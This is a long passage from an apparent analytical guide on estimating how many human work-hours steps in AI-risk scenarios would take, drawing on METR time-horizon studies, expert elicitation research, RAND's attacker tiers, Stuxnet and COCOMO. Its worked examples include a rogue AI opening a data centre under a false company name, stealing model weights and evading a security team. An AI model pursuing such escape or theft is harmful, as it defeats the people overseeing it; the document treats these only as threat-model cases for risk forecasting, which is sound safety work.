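The worker should be someone the analyst could in principle hire, such as "a web developer with five years' experience, new to this project, without AI help". AI 2027's *Security Forecast* shows how much the choice of worker can matter. It defines a "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would take, so an AI with a hacking horizon of 20 hours can do half of the tasks that take such a team up to 100 person-hours. If AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones means one person's working time, it is only 20 person-hours.

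A task's end point should be something an observer could check, such as "thirty shops, each of which has taken a paid order from a stranger" rather than "a working business". The Automated Coder milestone has a less clear end point. One reader asked where it falls in the wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their pay. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog conceded the weakness and said that the alternatives the group had considered seemed worse.

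Experts can then judge the parts separately, ideally parts that resemble work they have done. The analyst should ask for working time and waiting time as two numbers. It also helps to ask how likely the worker is to finish, because people imagining a task tend to imagine succeeding at it, and METR's contractors failed about half of the longer tasks.

For each part, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of the time needed. The low and high estimates should form a 90% interval, meaning that the expert expects one attempt in twenty to be quicker than the low estimate and one in twenty to be slower than the high one. It is better to ask for these two first, since people who have already named a middle estimate tend to stay close to it.

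Adding up the middle estimates for a task's parts can understate the total. Suppose an expert gives low, middle and high estimates of 7, 20 and 60 hours for opening one shop. On the same bell-curve assumption as for METR's times, the average is about 25 hours, so thirty shops would take about 750 hours, not 600. If the shops' times vary independently, the total will probably fall between 590 and 930 hours. If the expert has misjudged shops in general, the estimates for all thirty will be off in the same direction, and the total could be anywhere from 200 to 1,800 hours. The wider range is usually more realistic, since the expert is mostly uncertain about shops in general.

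Experts should give their first answers without hearing one another's, or the most senior or confident person will set the figure for everyone. The usual way to do this is the Delphi method, in which each expert answers alone, sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study of this kind, which used experts' estimates in nine models of how AI could add to cyber risk. The researchers also tried language models as simulated experts, which is much cheaper. But several copies of one model are unlikely to disagree as much as several people would, so the spread of their answers shouldn't be used in place of the experts'.

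The last job is to pool the answers. Here are invented figures from three experts for the 60 hours of planning in the shop example:

| Expert | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| C | 40 | 120 | 360 |

The geometric mean of the middle values is 60 hours. To get a 90% interval, a computer can pick one of the three experts at random, draw a time from that expert's range, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle is still 60 hours, and the interval is about 14 to 250 hours. This method is better than taking the geometric means of the ends of the ranges, which gives 20 to 180 hours, the same as B's range. The wider interval includes the disagreement between the experts as well as each one's own uncertainty.

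Pooling expert estimates only makes sense if the experts answered the same question. Kokotajlo's estimate was one year and Lifland's was 125, partly because they counted parallel work differently. The geometric mean is about 11 years, which neither would defend. When experts count differently, the analyst should settle how to count, ask them again, and publish their separate answers next to the pooled one. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' values separately, so readers can see the disagreement.

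## How accurate judged times prove to be

Checking an estimate requires a record of how long the task took someone. Most scenario steps have no such record, so the evidence on judged times comes from ordinary work, mostly student assignments and software. On familiar work, people estimate hours fairly well but badly misjudge how uncertain their estimates are. Language models, which several groups have tested since 2025, overestimate times more often than they underestimate them.

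### When people expect to finish

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called it the "planning fallacy" when people trust that their own project will go to plan, while knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it among 37 psychology students close to finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to hand it in after 33.9 days, but took 55.5. Only 30% met the date they had given as their best estimate. About half missed even the date they had given when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could.

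In a second study, students named a piece of coursework they meant to finish within a week. On average they were 74% certain of finishing by the time they predicted, and 37% did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

People seem to make this mistake because they think about their plans more than their past experience. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting, and 71% of their thoughts were about how they planned to do the work, while only 7% were about how earlier work had gone. The bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction. People who predicted when somebody else would finish guessed a date that was too late.

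An expert who answers "how long would this take you?" is like those students and will probably underestimate the time, while one who estimates for a hired stranger is like the observers and may overestimate it. Naming a worker the analyst could hire, as the previous section advised, may therefore change the direction of the error as well as the meaning of the estimate.

These are all calendar dates, though, and when people finish depends heavily on their deadlines. On average, students whose coursework had a deadline were 12.9 days away from it, predicted they would finish in 5.9 days, and took 11. A student who finished five days later than predicted may have worked as many hours as they expected but started late. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of a step's elapsed time, but a weak reason to raise an estimate of its working time.

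### Hours of work

*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviewed the research on how accurately people judge working time. It found an average error of 20 to 30%, with great variation between situations and about as much overestimation as underestimation. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too long, but projects of 100 hours or more overran their estimates by a median of about 20%.

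An error of that size hardly affects a comparison with a time horizon. In the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon had a 14% chance of completing a 320-hour step. If the step takes 20% longer than judged, the chance is 12%.

The 20% may overstate the bias in estimates for scenario steps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a project when they are optimistic about how long it will take, so the finished projects that researchers can study are the ones with more optimistic estimates. An analyst's estimate for a scenario step isn't selected this way, because nobody uses it to decide whether to start.

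Inexperience is the bigger worry. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that errors are large mainly when people have little experience of the work, and hardly anyone has experience of most scenario steps. Estimates for a stranger are also less certain because workers differ, by a factor of 2.3 among METR's testers.

The way a question is asked can also cause errors much larger than 20 or 30%. In one experiment, 74 software professionals estimated how long two jobs would take. Half of the professionals answered in work hours and half in workdays. For the smaller job, those who answered in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 hours, and those who answered in hours gave 45. For the larger job, the figures were 335 and 224. In another experiment, people estimating a medium-sized job gave a median of 195 hours if they had just estimated a large job, and 95 if they had just estimated a small one.

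Both effects could easily distort scenario estimates. An expert who estimates the steps of a scenario in order will probably make each estimate too close to the one before. A forecaster who answers in years, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did for the Automated Coder, may give a longer time than one who answers in hours.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People's ranges are much less reliable than their middle estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which students about to write a program gave a minimum and a maximum time, and were supposed to be 99% sure of each. About 2% of the actual times should have fallen outside these ranges, but 43% did.

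Software professionals did worse when they gave 90% intervals for how long a development project would take. Only 10% of their individual intervals contained the actual time. After they discussed it in teams, 40% did. This was a single project, and it may have been an unlucky one, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

People don't seem to adjust their ranges to the level of confidence requested. When researchers asked four groups for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% intervals, the groups gave ranges of about the same width. As a rule of thumb for software work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that the range from minimum to maximum contains the actual result in 50 to 70% of cases, whatever confidence level the researcher asks for.

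People give narrow intervals partly because they want to look competent. In one study, software managers compared two developers who both gave 90% intervals. One gave wide intervals that contained the result 80% of the time, and the other gave narrow ones that contained it 60% of the time. Most managers preferred the developer with the narrow intervals and thought that person knew more about the task.

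An analyst can roughly correct for ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the expert's range of 7 to 60 hours for opening one online shop really has a 60% chance of containing the time. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a 60% range reaches 0.84 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 90% range reaches 1.64. To have a 90% chance of containing the time, the expert's range therefore has to be 1.95 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5 to 170 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon then has between a 22% and a 92% chance of opening the shop, compared with 41% to 82% under the expert's own range.

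People are much less overconfident when researchers name a wide range, such as half to twice the middle estimate, and ask how likely the result is to fall inside it, instead of asking people for a range. This doesn't work for narrow ranges. Software developers thought a project was at least 60% likely to come within 10% of its estimate, but only 15% of the projects did.

An analyst can set the range from an estimator's past errors, expressed as ratios of actual to estimated time. Suppose 5% of the estimator's earlier jobs took less than 0.8 times the estimate, and 5% took more than twice the estimate. A new estimate of 100 hours then has a 90% interval of 80 to 200 hours. The earlier jobs can be of any size, which helps with scenario steps because there are no records of the steps themselves. The method assumes that the estimator will be no worse at unfamiliar work, so the interval is probably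 too narrow.

### Short tasks and long ones

In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) tested tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes. They found that people overestimated the time for tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimated it for the long ones. If the same pattern held at every scale, estimates for scenario steps would usually be too low.

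But "long" seems to mean long compared with whatever else the person has in mind. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had been there. In the first session the longest interval was 847 milliseconds, and people made it too short. A week later the same interval was the shortest of a new set, and they made it too long.

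Estimates drift towards the middle of the range of durations the estimator is used to. Suppose that a security tester's usual job takes 20 hours, and that the tester's estimates go only 70% of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from that job to the true time. (The 70% is invented.) A step that really takes 320 hours gets an estimate of about 139 hours, so the agent's chance of completing it appears to be 25% rather than 14%. A tester used to operations lasting a year would overestimate the step instead. Still, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that staying near the middle gives more accurate estimates on average when people are very unsure.

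In records of real projects, part of the pattern is a statistical illusion. Suppose ten equally good workers do the same job, which is estimated to take each of them 100 hours. Some have bad luck and take 130 hours, and others take 80. A researcher who sorts the results by actual time will find that the "long" jobs ran over and the "short" ones finished early, even though all ten workers did the same job.

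Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of time estimates and task size. All seven that measured size by actual time found that people underestimated larger tasks more. The studies that measured size by estimated time found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. These studies are more useful to an analyst who has an estimate but no actual time, and they give little reason to increase an estimate just because it is long.

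### Hours with and without AI

METR's trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), showed how badly people can misjudge how long their own work takes. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI.

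The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, yet after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with 34 economists forecasting 39% and 54 machine-learning experts forecasting 38%.

The developers' forecasts were still informative about which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.59 means that the forecasts accounted for only about a third of the variation in actual time, even though the tasks were short and the developers knew the code very well. One developer expected to need an hour, without AI, to fix a program that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences, but took 24 minutes.

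Misjudging how AI affects speed matters here because scenario steps need times for people working without AI, and most experts now work with it. Suppose an expert remembers a job that took ten hours with AI. If the expert believes AI saved 20% of the time, they will estimate 12.5 hours for an unaided person. If AI actually added 19%, the true figure is 8.4 hours, and the expert's estimate is about 50% too high.

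AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the size and even the direction of this error may have changed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers didn't take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

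METR (2026) published raw estimates from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks done with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because between 30 and 50% of the developers admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer also completed none of the tasks for which AI wasn't allowed. The published results don't compare forecasts with actual times, so we can't tell whether developers' forecasts have become more accurate.

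The experiment also shows that it is getting harder to time people working without AI, so unaided times will increasingly come from memory and guesswork. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and a scenario analyst would want those 20-hour figures. Others had trouble saying how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the AI ran. In METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, nobody worked unaided.

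METR is wary of such guesses. In May, METR (2026) warned readers of its own survey on AI use that people in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed of how much AI had changed the value of their work, perhaps because they had that result in mind.

### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate times for thousands of tasks, which would be impractical for experts. Anthropic tested how well its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimates times, using 1,000 tickets (written requests for a fix or a new feature) from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated how long each ticket would take, then tracked their time. The model saw only the ticket's title and description, whereas the developers knew the code.

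The model ranked the jobs by length nearly as well as the developers did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. It was much worse than they were at judging how far apart the lengths were. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true times was 0.46 for the model and 0.67 for the developers. On a logarithmic scale, a developer's estimate narrows the spread of likely times by about a quarter, while the model's narrows it by about a ninth. Showing the model ten tickets with their true times hardly helped.

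The model's estimates were too long overall. They were also bunched together, too long for short jobs and too short for long ones. Sorting the jobs by actual time may create some of this apparent bunching, but the developers' estimates for the same tickets were less bunched.

Anthropic also tested the model's consistency by wording the request for a time estimate in different ways on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. The model's estimates are therefore far more consistent than accurate, which is another reason not to treat their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

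In February, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI. Staff gave their own estimates for 34 of the transcripts. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of theirs, and the logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

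That looks much better than Anthropic's 0.46, but Anthropic compared the model's estimates with tracked times, while METR compared them with people's guesses. A model can easily make the same mistakes as people. Most of the model's estimates were longer than the staff's, partly because staff specialise in their tasks and so work faster than a generic engineer. The researcher concluded that the method can probably distinguish a 10-fold time saving from a 100-fold one, which is about as precise as a scenario analyst should expect it to be.

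Time horizons for one benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks rest entirely on such estimates, because its creator had no money to time people. Four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on each task. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own guesses for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' estimates, were lower than the models' by a factor of about three for the easiest score and eight for the hardest.

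With the models' time estimates, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on this benchmark. Adjusting those estimates to match the creator's guesses lowers the horizon to between 5 and 13 hours, close to METR's 12, though the creator suspects the match is a coincidence. The doubling time changed much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7. It also changed much less than the horizon when ErnestScribbler varied METR's human times. Model-made estimates are therefore more reliable for measuring how fast horizons grow than how long they are, and comparing a scenario step with a horizon requires knowing the horizon's length.

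If a model's estimate for a step is too long, comparing it with METR's horizons makes AI look further from being able to do the step than it is. The error cancels if the same model also estimated the human times used to calculate the horizon, and those estimates were too long by the same factor. For steps of several hundred hours, it is unclear whether the model's estimates would be too long or too short, because they were too short for the longest software tickets but apparently much too long for the hardest machine-learning scores.

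### Inferring hours from what models can do

Instead of asking for times, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked them out from which AI models succeed at which tasks. They borrowed a method from educational testing that rates pupils and exam questions on one scale. With p for a model's chance of completing a task,

log(p/(1−p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a reflects how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A task that only the best models complete gets a high b.

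Liu and colleagues compared difficulty, b, with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks. The logarithm of the time rose nearly linearly with b, and the fitted line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that the line fits less well in that range.

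The researchers tested the method on tasks outside METR's set. For Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded times, but they explained only 45% of the variation in those times. Two leading models that estimated the times directly ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, the inferred times also matched people's rough time bands better than the models' direct estimates did.

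The recorded Cybench times are the fastest teams' times, as in Peters's first study. An ordinary security professional would probably take longer, so for such a person the models' direct estimates may be more accurate than they look. The inferred times may be too short for that person, because they match the fastest teams' times even though they come from a scale based on METR's contractors.

The method has two weaknesses for scenario work. First, it can't assign a time to a task that no model has completed, and many of the steps that worry scenario writers are such tasks. Liu and colleagues left them out of the Cybench test. Second, the reasoning becomes circular. Suppose a step takes a person five hours, but most AI agents fail it because it involves haggling with a supplier. The method would assign it a much longer time, perhaps 40 hours. Comparing that figure with a model's time horizon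 might correctly predict whether the model succeeds, but only because the figure came from the agents' results. An analyst who already has those results doesn't need the time estimate.

### Tasks that people never finished

Every other comparison of an estimate with an outcome has a milder version of the same gap, because unfinished tasks have no completion time. In the thesis study, the average of 55.5 days covers only the 33 students who handed in their work. The other four still hadn't done so when the records stopped, two semesters after the survey. If two semesters are about 240 days, counting those four, about one student in nine, would raise the average to at least 75 days.

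For a scenario step, the share of people who would never finish is probably far higher, as the failure rate of METR's contractors suggests. An expert's time estimate for "evade a security team for a month" applies at best to the people who succeed. The closest thing to a test of how well people judge their chance of success comes from the students, who were 74% confident of finishing their coursework on time, twice the rate at which they did.

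## Comparable human projects

Experts' estimates are least reliable for work that nobody has done, which includes most scenario steps. An analyst can instead find a similar finished project and count the hours people spent on it. Staff lists and dates survive for many large projects, so the count can rest on records, but the analyst still has to judge which projects are similar and which of their hours to include. For Stuxnet, a well-studied computer attack, those choices change the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

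### From headcount to hours

The method has five steps:

1. Choose finished projects that resemble the scenario step, preferably several.
2. Find the average number of people on each, and how long it lasted.
3. Multiply the two to get person-hours.
4. Take away the share of the work that the step doesn't need.
5. Multiply by a factor for anything the step adds, such as secrecy.

With N for the average headcount, M for the length in months, u for the share of unneeded work and s for the added difficulty, the estimate in person-hours is

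H = N × M × 167 × (1 − u) × s

Suppose a rogue AI in a scenario opens a small data centre under a false company name, so that it has computers to run on. The numbers here are invented. The analyst finds a firm that opened a similar centre in nine months with an average of 12 people, or about 18,000 person-hours. About 30% of those hours went on winning customers, which the AI doesn't need to do, so 12,600 remain. Hiding the owner might double the work, which would bring the estimate to about 25,000 person-hours.

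As in the online-shop example, the project's length is the number to compare with a time horizon, rather than the total hours. Nobody at the firm can have worked on any part of the project for more than nine months, so its longest indivisible task took at most 1,500 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of completing a 1,500-hour task and a 0.4% chance of completing a 25,000-hour one. The longest task was probably much shorter than nine months, but staff lists seldom show how much shorter.

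### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, has published team sizes relevant to a common scenario step, the theft of a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five tiers, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), so that AI companies could work out which attackers their security would stop. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the tier definitions and applied them to the theft of training methods.

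| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Person-hours | Most hours for any one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 | 24–48 | 24–48 |
| OC2: lone professionals | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | 120–240 | 120–240 |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million | 5,000–10,000 | 500–1,000 |
| OC4: leading state groups | 100 | a year | $10 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |
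| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | 4–10 million | 4,000–10,000 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume a working year is 2,000 hours, "several" means three to six, and "years" means two to five.

These figures describe attackers and are not based on measurements of actual thefts. RAND defined the tiers with the help of experts and treats them as thresholds on a continuum. Each tier covers operations up to roughly the strength of the team in its definition, so ten people working for several months is near the top of OC3 rather than typical of it. Citing RAND for the claim that stealing weights takes 200,000 hours would mistake a description of the attacker for a measurement of the job.

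RAND's experts also scored how feasible each kind of attack is for each tier, but no score covers a whole theft. Each score reflects how likely one operation is to carry out one part of a theft, such as getting a password, against an average technology company with basic security.

If the analyst knows how good the defence is, the tiers can give a rough range for the work a theft would take. Suppose a company's security would stop an OC3 attacker but not an OC4 one. A theft would then take between about 7,500 and 200,000 person-hours, with a geometric mean of about 39,000. Hours per person, the measure that matters for time horizons, have a much narrower range of about 750 to 2,000, which is less than one and a half doublings.

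The OC4 headcount, at least, looks plausible. According to RAND, the strongest countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. A hundred operations of 200,000 hours each would take 10,000 people a year of full-time work, and RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

The OC4 hours probably leave out a lot of earlier labour. The budget is only $50 per person-hour, which would barely cover the pay of experienced specialists, let alone equipment. RAND points out that states build up tools and access over many years and reuse them, so one more operation costs far less than the first. An AI that started without such tools would have to build, buy or steal them, so the OC4 hours are too low for that case.

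An AI agent that already works inside the company is in a very different position from a criminal gang. RAND puts insiders in the same category as the gang, OC3, because defending against either takes about the same investment, but it says insiders have far fewer resources and a great deal of access. It gives no team size or duration for them, so the estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 hours does not cover theft by an insider.

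The time a theft takes also depends on the defender's mistakes. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could learn a company's training methods by exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Some thefts would then take a few dozen hours. Training methods are easier to steal than weights, though, because an employee can reveal one in conversation.

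### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Most observers believe the United States and Israel made it. Neither government has published how it staffed the project, so all staffing estimates come from outsiders.

Symantec, a security company that analyzed Stuxnet's code, gives the smallest estimate. Its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that a core team of five to ten people worked for six months, or about 5,000 to 10,000 person-hours, which matches the OC3 range. The estimate excludes quality assurance and management, and Symantec thought many other resources had probably been involved as well.

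Others estimated Stuxnet's cost in money. Ralph Langner, a researcher who also analysed the code, put development at about $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University professor of science and technology studies, counted the attackers' whole effort and concluded that they probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions, according to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017).

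A Dutch press report in 2024 put the cost of Stuxnet at over $1 billion. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley found that figure hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it. A reader's comment under the article relays an estimate from Costin Raiu, former head of research at the security company Kaspersky, of $20 million for the worm and $1 billion for the whole operation, which may explain the figure.

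To turn these sums into hours, assume that an hour of skilled work costs $100, including overheads:

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | core development team | not given | 5,000–10,000 |
| Langner | development | $10 million | 100,000 |
| Raiu | the worm | $20 million | 200,000 |
| Slayton | the attackers' whole effort | hundreds of millions | several million |
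| Raiu | the whole operation | $1 billion | 10 million |

The conversion treats all the money as pay, so it overstates the hours, though perhaps not by much if, as Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, skilled labour was the main cost on both sides.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different work. Symantec's figure is for writing the software, while the largest figures include the intelligence work, which Slayton considers the main expense. The attackers needed to know how the plant ran, and engineers share much of that knowledge without writing it down, so someone had to collect it by old-fashioned spying. The larger Stuxnet figures are therefore a better guide to a step like "sabotage a power station", which would need spying too. The smaller ones are closer for "write a sophisticated worm".

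Stuxnet also provides a rare estimate of how much secrecy adds to a project's cost. In an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), the writer, apparently Langner, estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment. If so, secrecy at least doubled the work. This is only one analyst's judgement. The operation was also unusually careful, so a factor of two seems high for a scenario step that only has to avoid attention for a few weeks.

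### Exploits and atomic bombs

RAND has better data on a much smaller job, writing an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in someone else's software. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Once someone had found the flaw, the median time to a working exploit was 22 days, and most took between 6 and 37 days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives this median as about three weeks.

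These are calendar days. If the developer worked on nothing else and took weekends off, 22 days is about 125 working hours, and the range of 6 to 37 days is about 35 to 210 hours.

The figure leaves out the search for the flaw, which may well take longer than writing the exploit, and flaws that somebody worked on but never managed to exploit. The people who did this work were specialists in a field that moves quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Ablon and Bogart's finding that such researchers lose their relevance after about three years on average. An ordinary security professional would probably need more than 125 hours.

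The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is at the other end of the scale. Vincent Jones's official history, *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* (1985), gives a peak workforce of about 129,000 in June 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein has estimated that about half a million people worked on the project in total, because many left and were replaced.

Using the wrong headcount for the Manhattan Project leads to a large error in the estimate. The project ran for about three years from the summer of 1942. Counting all half a million workers for three years gives 3 billion person-hours, but few of them stayed that long. Counting the peak workforce for three years gives about 770 million, but the project was at its peak only briefly. If the workforce rose steadily to the peak and then fell steadily, the average was half the peak, which gives about 390 million. This is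 the best of the three estimates, though it ignores wartime overtime.

Most of that labour had little to do with research. About 84,500 of the 129,000 workers were in construction, and another 40,500 ran the plants. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had a few thousand staff at its height. If it accounted for 3% of the hours, designing the bombs took about 12 million hours. People who compare a scenario with the Manhattan Project usually mean a large secret research effort, which the laboratory matches better than the whole project does.

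### Lines of code

Software projects have left better records than secret operations have. In 1981 the engineer Barry Boehm published a formula called COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which he had fitted to 63 finished projects. Its simplest version is

E = a × K^b

Here E is the effort in person-months of 152 hours, and K is the length of the program in thousands of lines. The constants a and b are 2.4 and 1.05 for a small team doing familiar work, and 3.6 and 1.20 for software that has to meet tight constraints, such as the control system of an aircraft. Because b is greater than 1, a program twice as long takes more than twice the effort.

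Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, developed the *MirrorCode* test with METR. AI models have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. One of them is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours) to rebuild it. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), estimates that the hardest programs would take weeks to months.

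For 16,000 lines, COCOMO's small-team constants give 44 person-months, or about 6,700 hours. That is 10 to 84 times Epoch AI's range.

Much of the gap exists because the two jobs differ. According to Epoch AI, the AI in MirrorCode has the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program on any input to see the output. So other people have already decided what the program should do, and the builder can check each part against a working copy. The teams on Boehm's projects had to design something new, document it and manage the people involved. COCOMO's companion formula for duration, 2.5 × E^0.38 months, implies that a project of this size would take an average of four people about ten and a half months. Epoch AI's engineer works alone, with nobody to coordinate with.

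Boehm's projects are also from the 1970s and earlier, before programmers had modern languages or large libraries of free code. COCOMO's estimates are therefore too high for work today, by an unknown amount.

However, Epoch AI's low estimate of 80 hours looks too short. To rebuild gotree in that time, an engineer would have to write 200 lines an hour, or more than three a minute for two working weeks, while also working out how the program behaves. That seems possible only if the new version were much shorter than the old one. Nobody has timed a person on the task, so the range is a judgement, and people usually make such ranges too narrow.

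The choice between Epoch AI's estimates and COCOMO's depends on what the AI would start with. Epoch AI's are the closer comparison if a scenario step involves copying a tool that the AI can run and test against. If the AI has to work out for itself what the software should do, COCOMO's projects are more similar, even after a large discount to their estimates for modern tools.

Judging whether AI could carry out scenario steps by its results on precisely specified software projects can make it look far more capable than it is. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. COCOMO puts the project at 6,700 hours of human work, but that doesn't mean the model could do any 6,700-hour step. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the project, 80 hours, is several times the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for the previous version, Opus 4.6. Part of the difference may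 be that the models had seen the original code in training, which Epoch AI can't rule out. Precise instructions and a way to check every answer presumably help a great deal too, and few scenario steps come with either.

### Which way the records err

An analyst who looks for comparable break-ins will find the successful ones, but not the hours that other groups spent on failed attempts. If each attempt takes 7,500 person-hours and one in three succeeds, the records will list 7,500 hours for each success, but it takes an average of 22,500 hours of work to get one. The second figure is more relevant for a step that an AI can retry. If the AI has only one attempt, 7,500 hours is the effort involved, but the analyst can't tell from the records that the attempt has a two-in-three chance of failure.

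Coordination has the opposite effect. Ten people can form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people can form 4,950. Large teams therefore spend many hours keeping each other informed, and the records include those hours as work. If coordination explains why b is greater than 1, COCOMO gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A program 100 times as long takes 126 to 251 times the effort, or 1.3 to 2.5 times as much per line. An AI agent working alone would avoid some of this coordination. Many copies working together might not, although unlike new colleagues they would at least share the same training.

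Labour figures taken from a project's payroll include the work spent on dead ends. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of producing fissile material at the same time because nobody knew which would work, and its headcount includes the people who worked on all of them. Someone who already knew which method worked could skip most of that labour, so such totals are too high for a scenario step that copies something known.

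Estimates based on the finished product, by contrast, can leave out abandoned work. Symantec estimated the size of Stuxnet's team from the code, which shows little of what the programmers tried and dropped. Slayton points out that successful intruders in general rarely reveal their false starts, although these are part of the cost. Symantec's figure of 5,000 to 10,000 hours may be reasonable for a team repeating the work but too low for the team that first made Stuxnet.

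Secrecy hides the existence of some projects, as well as the hours spent on others. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. The known cases are therefore mostly operations that somebody caught. They are a poor guide to the labour needed for a scenario step that requires the AI to stay hidden, because operations that stayed hidden may have taken more care and labour.

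It is also unclear how far any single case generalises. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, called Stuxnet a probable outlier and thought that researchers could get better data from war games and simulated networks. Slayton replied that physically damaging attacks like Stuxnet are becoming more common, but agreed that the costs were uncertain. Slayton, whose own estimates were good only to an order of magnitude, had done the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are.

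Slayton was sceptical about war games, too. In 2015 Slayton had asked an organiser of a cyber defence exercise run by the US National Security Agency how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organiser replied that they didn't record attempts because doing so would distract the attackers, and that the exercises weren't realistic enough to be a good source anyway. Simulated networks such as AISI's have since produced a few expert estimates of how many hours attacks take, but they aren't fully realistic either.

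### Correcting for overruns

Some figures for comparable projects are plans or forecasts rather than records, and plans tend to be too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a correction called reference-class forecasting from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, measures how far each one missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

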